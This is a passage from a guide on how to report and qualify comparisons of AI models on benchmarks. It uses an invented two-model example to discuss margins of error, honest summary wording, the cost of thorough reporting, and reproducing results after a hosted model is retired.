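| "The difference in output caps doesn't explain Alder 3's lead." | Bounds that don't overlap, or a test with equal caps | Yes |
| "Alder 3 is better than Birch 2 at competition math." | Several math tests and budgets, settings that suit each model, and a check for contamination | No |
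| "Alder 3 is more capable than Birch 2." | The same evidence in many fields, with a stated limit on computation and help | No |

The second claim can be about how the models compare on these 200 problems or on similar problems in general. For these 200 alone, the only uncertainty is the variation between runs, and the margin of error for the gap is about 3 points. For similar problems, the choice of problems adds uncertainty, and the margin is about 5.5 points. A 4-point lead would therefore support the narrow claim but not the general one. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST proposes a statistical model that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current methods, and illustrates it with 22 models on three benchmarks.

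A short summary can state the main qualifications without a table, as in this example: "In November 2026, Alder 3 solved 76% of 200 math problems and Birch 2 solved 66%. Alder 3 had half the output cap of Birch 2 and ran at an unknown temperature. With its cap halved to match, Birch 2 solved 60%." The first sentence is still true if a journalist quotes it alone.

If the score ranges overlap or the ranking changes with the token limit, the summary should say that the test didn't settle which model was better. Naming the higher-scoring model and putting the problem in a footnote would mislead most readers.

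### Can evaluators afford full reporting?

Recording settings and token counts takes very little work, because the evaluator's software already sends the settings and the interface returns the counts. Extra runs cost money, but the open-weight model is often the cheaper one to run. In the invented example, the two sets of runs at other temperatures would cost about $92, roughly half what the evaluator had already spent on Alder. Testing a lower cap costs nothing if the evaluator has kept the responses.

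Stored data alone can reveal weak conclusions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examined seven claims and assumptions from its own study of how models analyse prompts, and only one remained strongly supported. It found every failure without collecting new data.

On long agent tasks, repeating the closed model's runs or giving it ten times the budget can cost thousands of dollars. The International Network says it is an open question which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. They could reasonably start by recording everything, then run the tests on the open-weight model, and then spend any remaining money on the closed model's truncated responses. An evaluator who can't afford the last step can still publish the bounds.

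### Results that nobody can repeat

Closed interfaces change quickly and hosted models can disappear within months, so even a careful record may describe a test that nobody can run again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that its researchers could no longer query ten of the fifteen models it names when they checked on August 17, 2026. One of these was Gemma 3 12B, which their host had retired on July 15. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run that model because Google publishes its weights, but nobody outside the company can run a closed model after it is retired.

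Hariri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Exact replay reproduces the same responses and scores, which requires the same software, hardware, number formats and grouping of requests. Outsiders can't control these on a closed model's servers, so they can't replay its results exactly. Distributional reproducibility requires only that a new run give a statistically compatible score, by a standard the evaluator states in advance. This is possible for a closed model as long as its developer keeps offering the same version.

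With this record, other researchers can still regrade the stored responses, correct mistakes in the answer key or recalculate the score at a smaller token cap after the model is retired. They can also see that a result from November 2026 applies to a version that customers can no longer buy.

An open-weight model can also help explain later changes. Suppose the evaluator keeps a copy of Birch's weights and the software that runs them, and repeats the test on both models six months later. If both scores fall, the most likely cause is the evaluator's own prompts or grading. If Birch's score stays the same and Alder's falls by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed in Alder or its interface.
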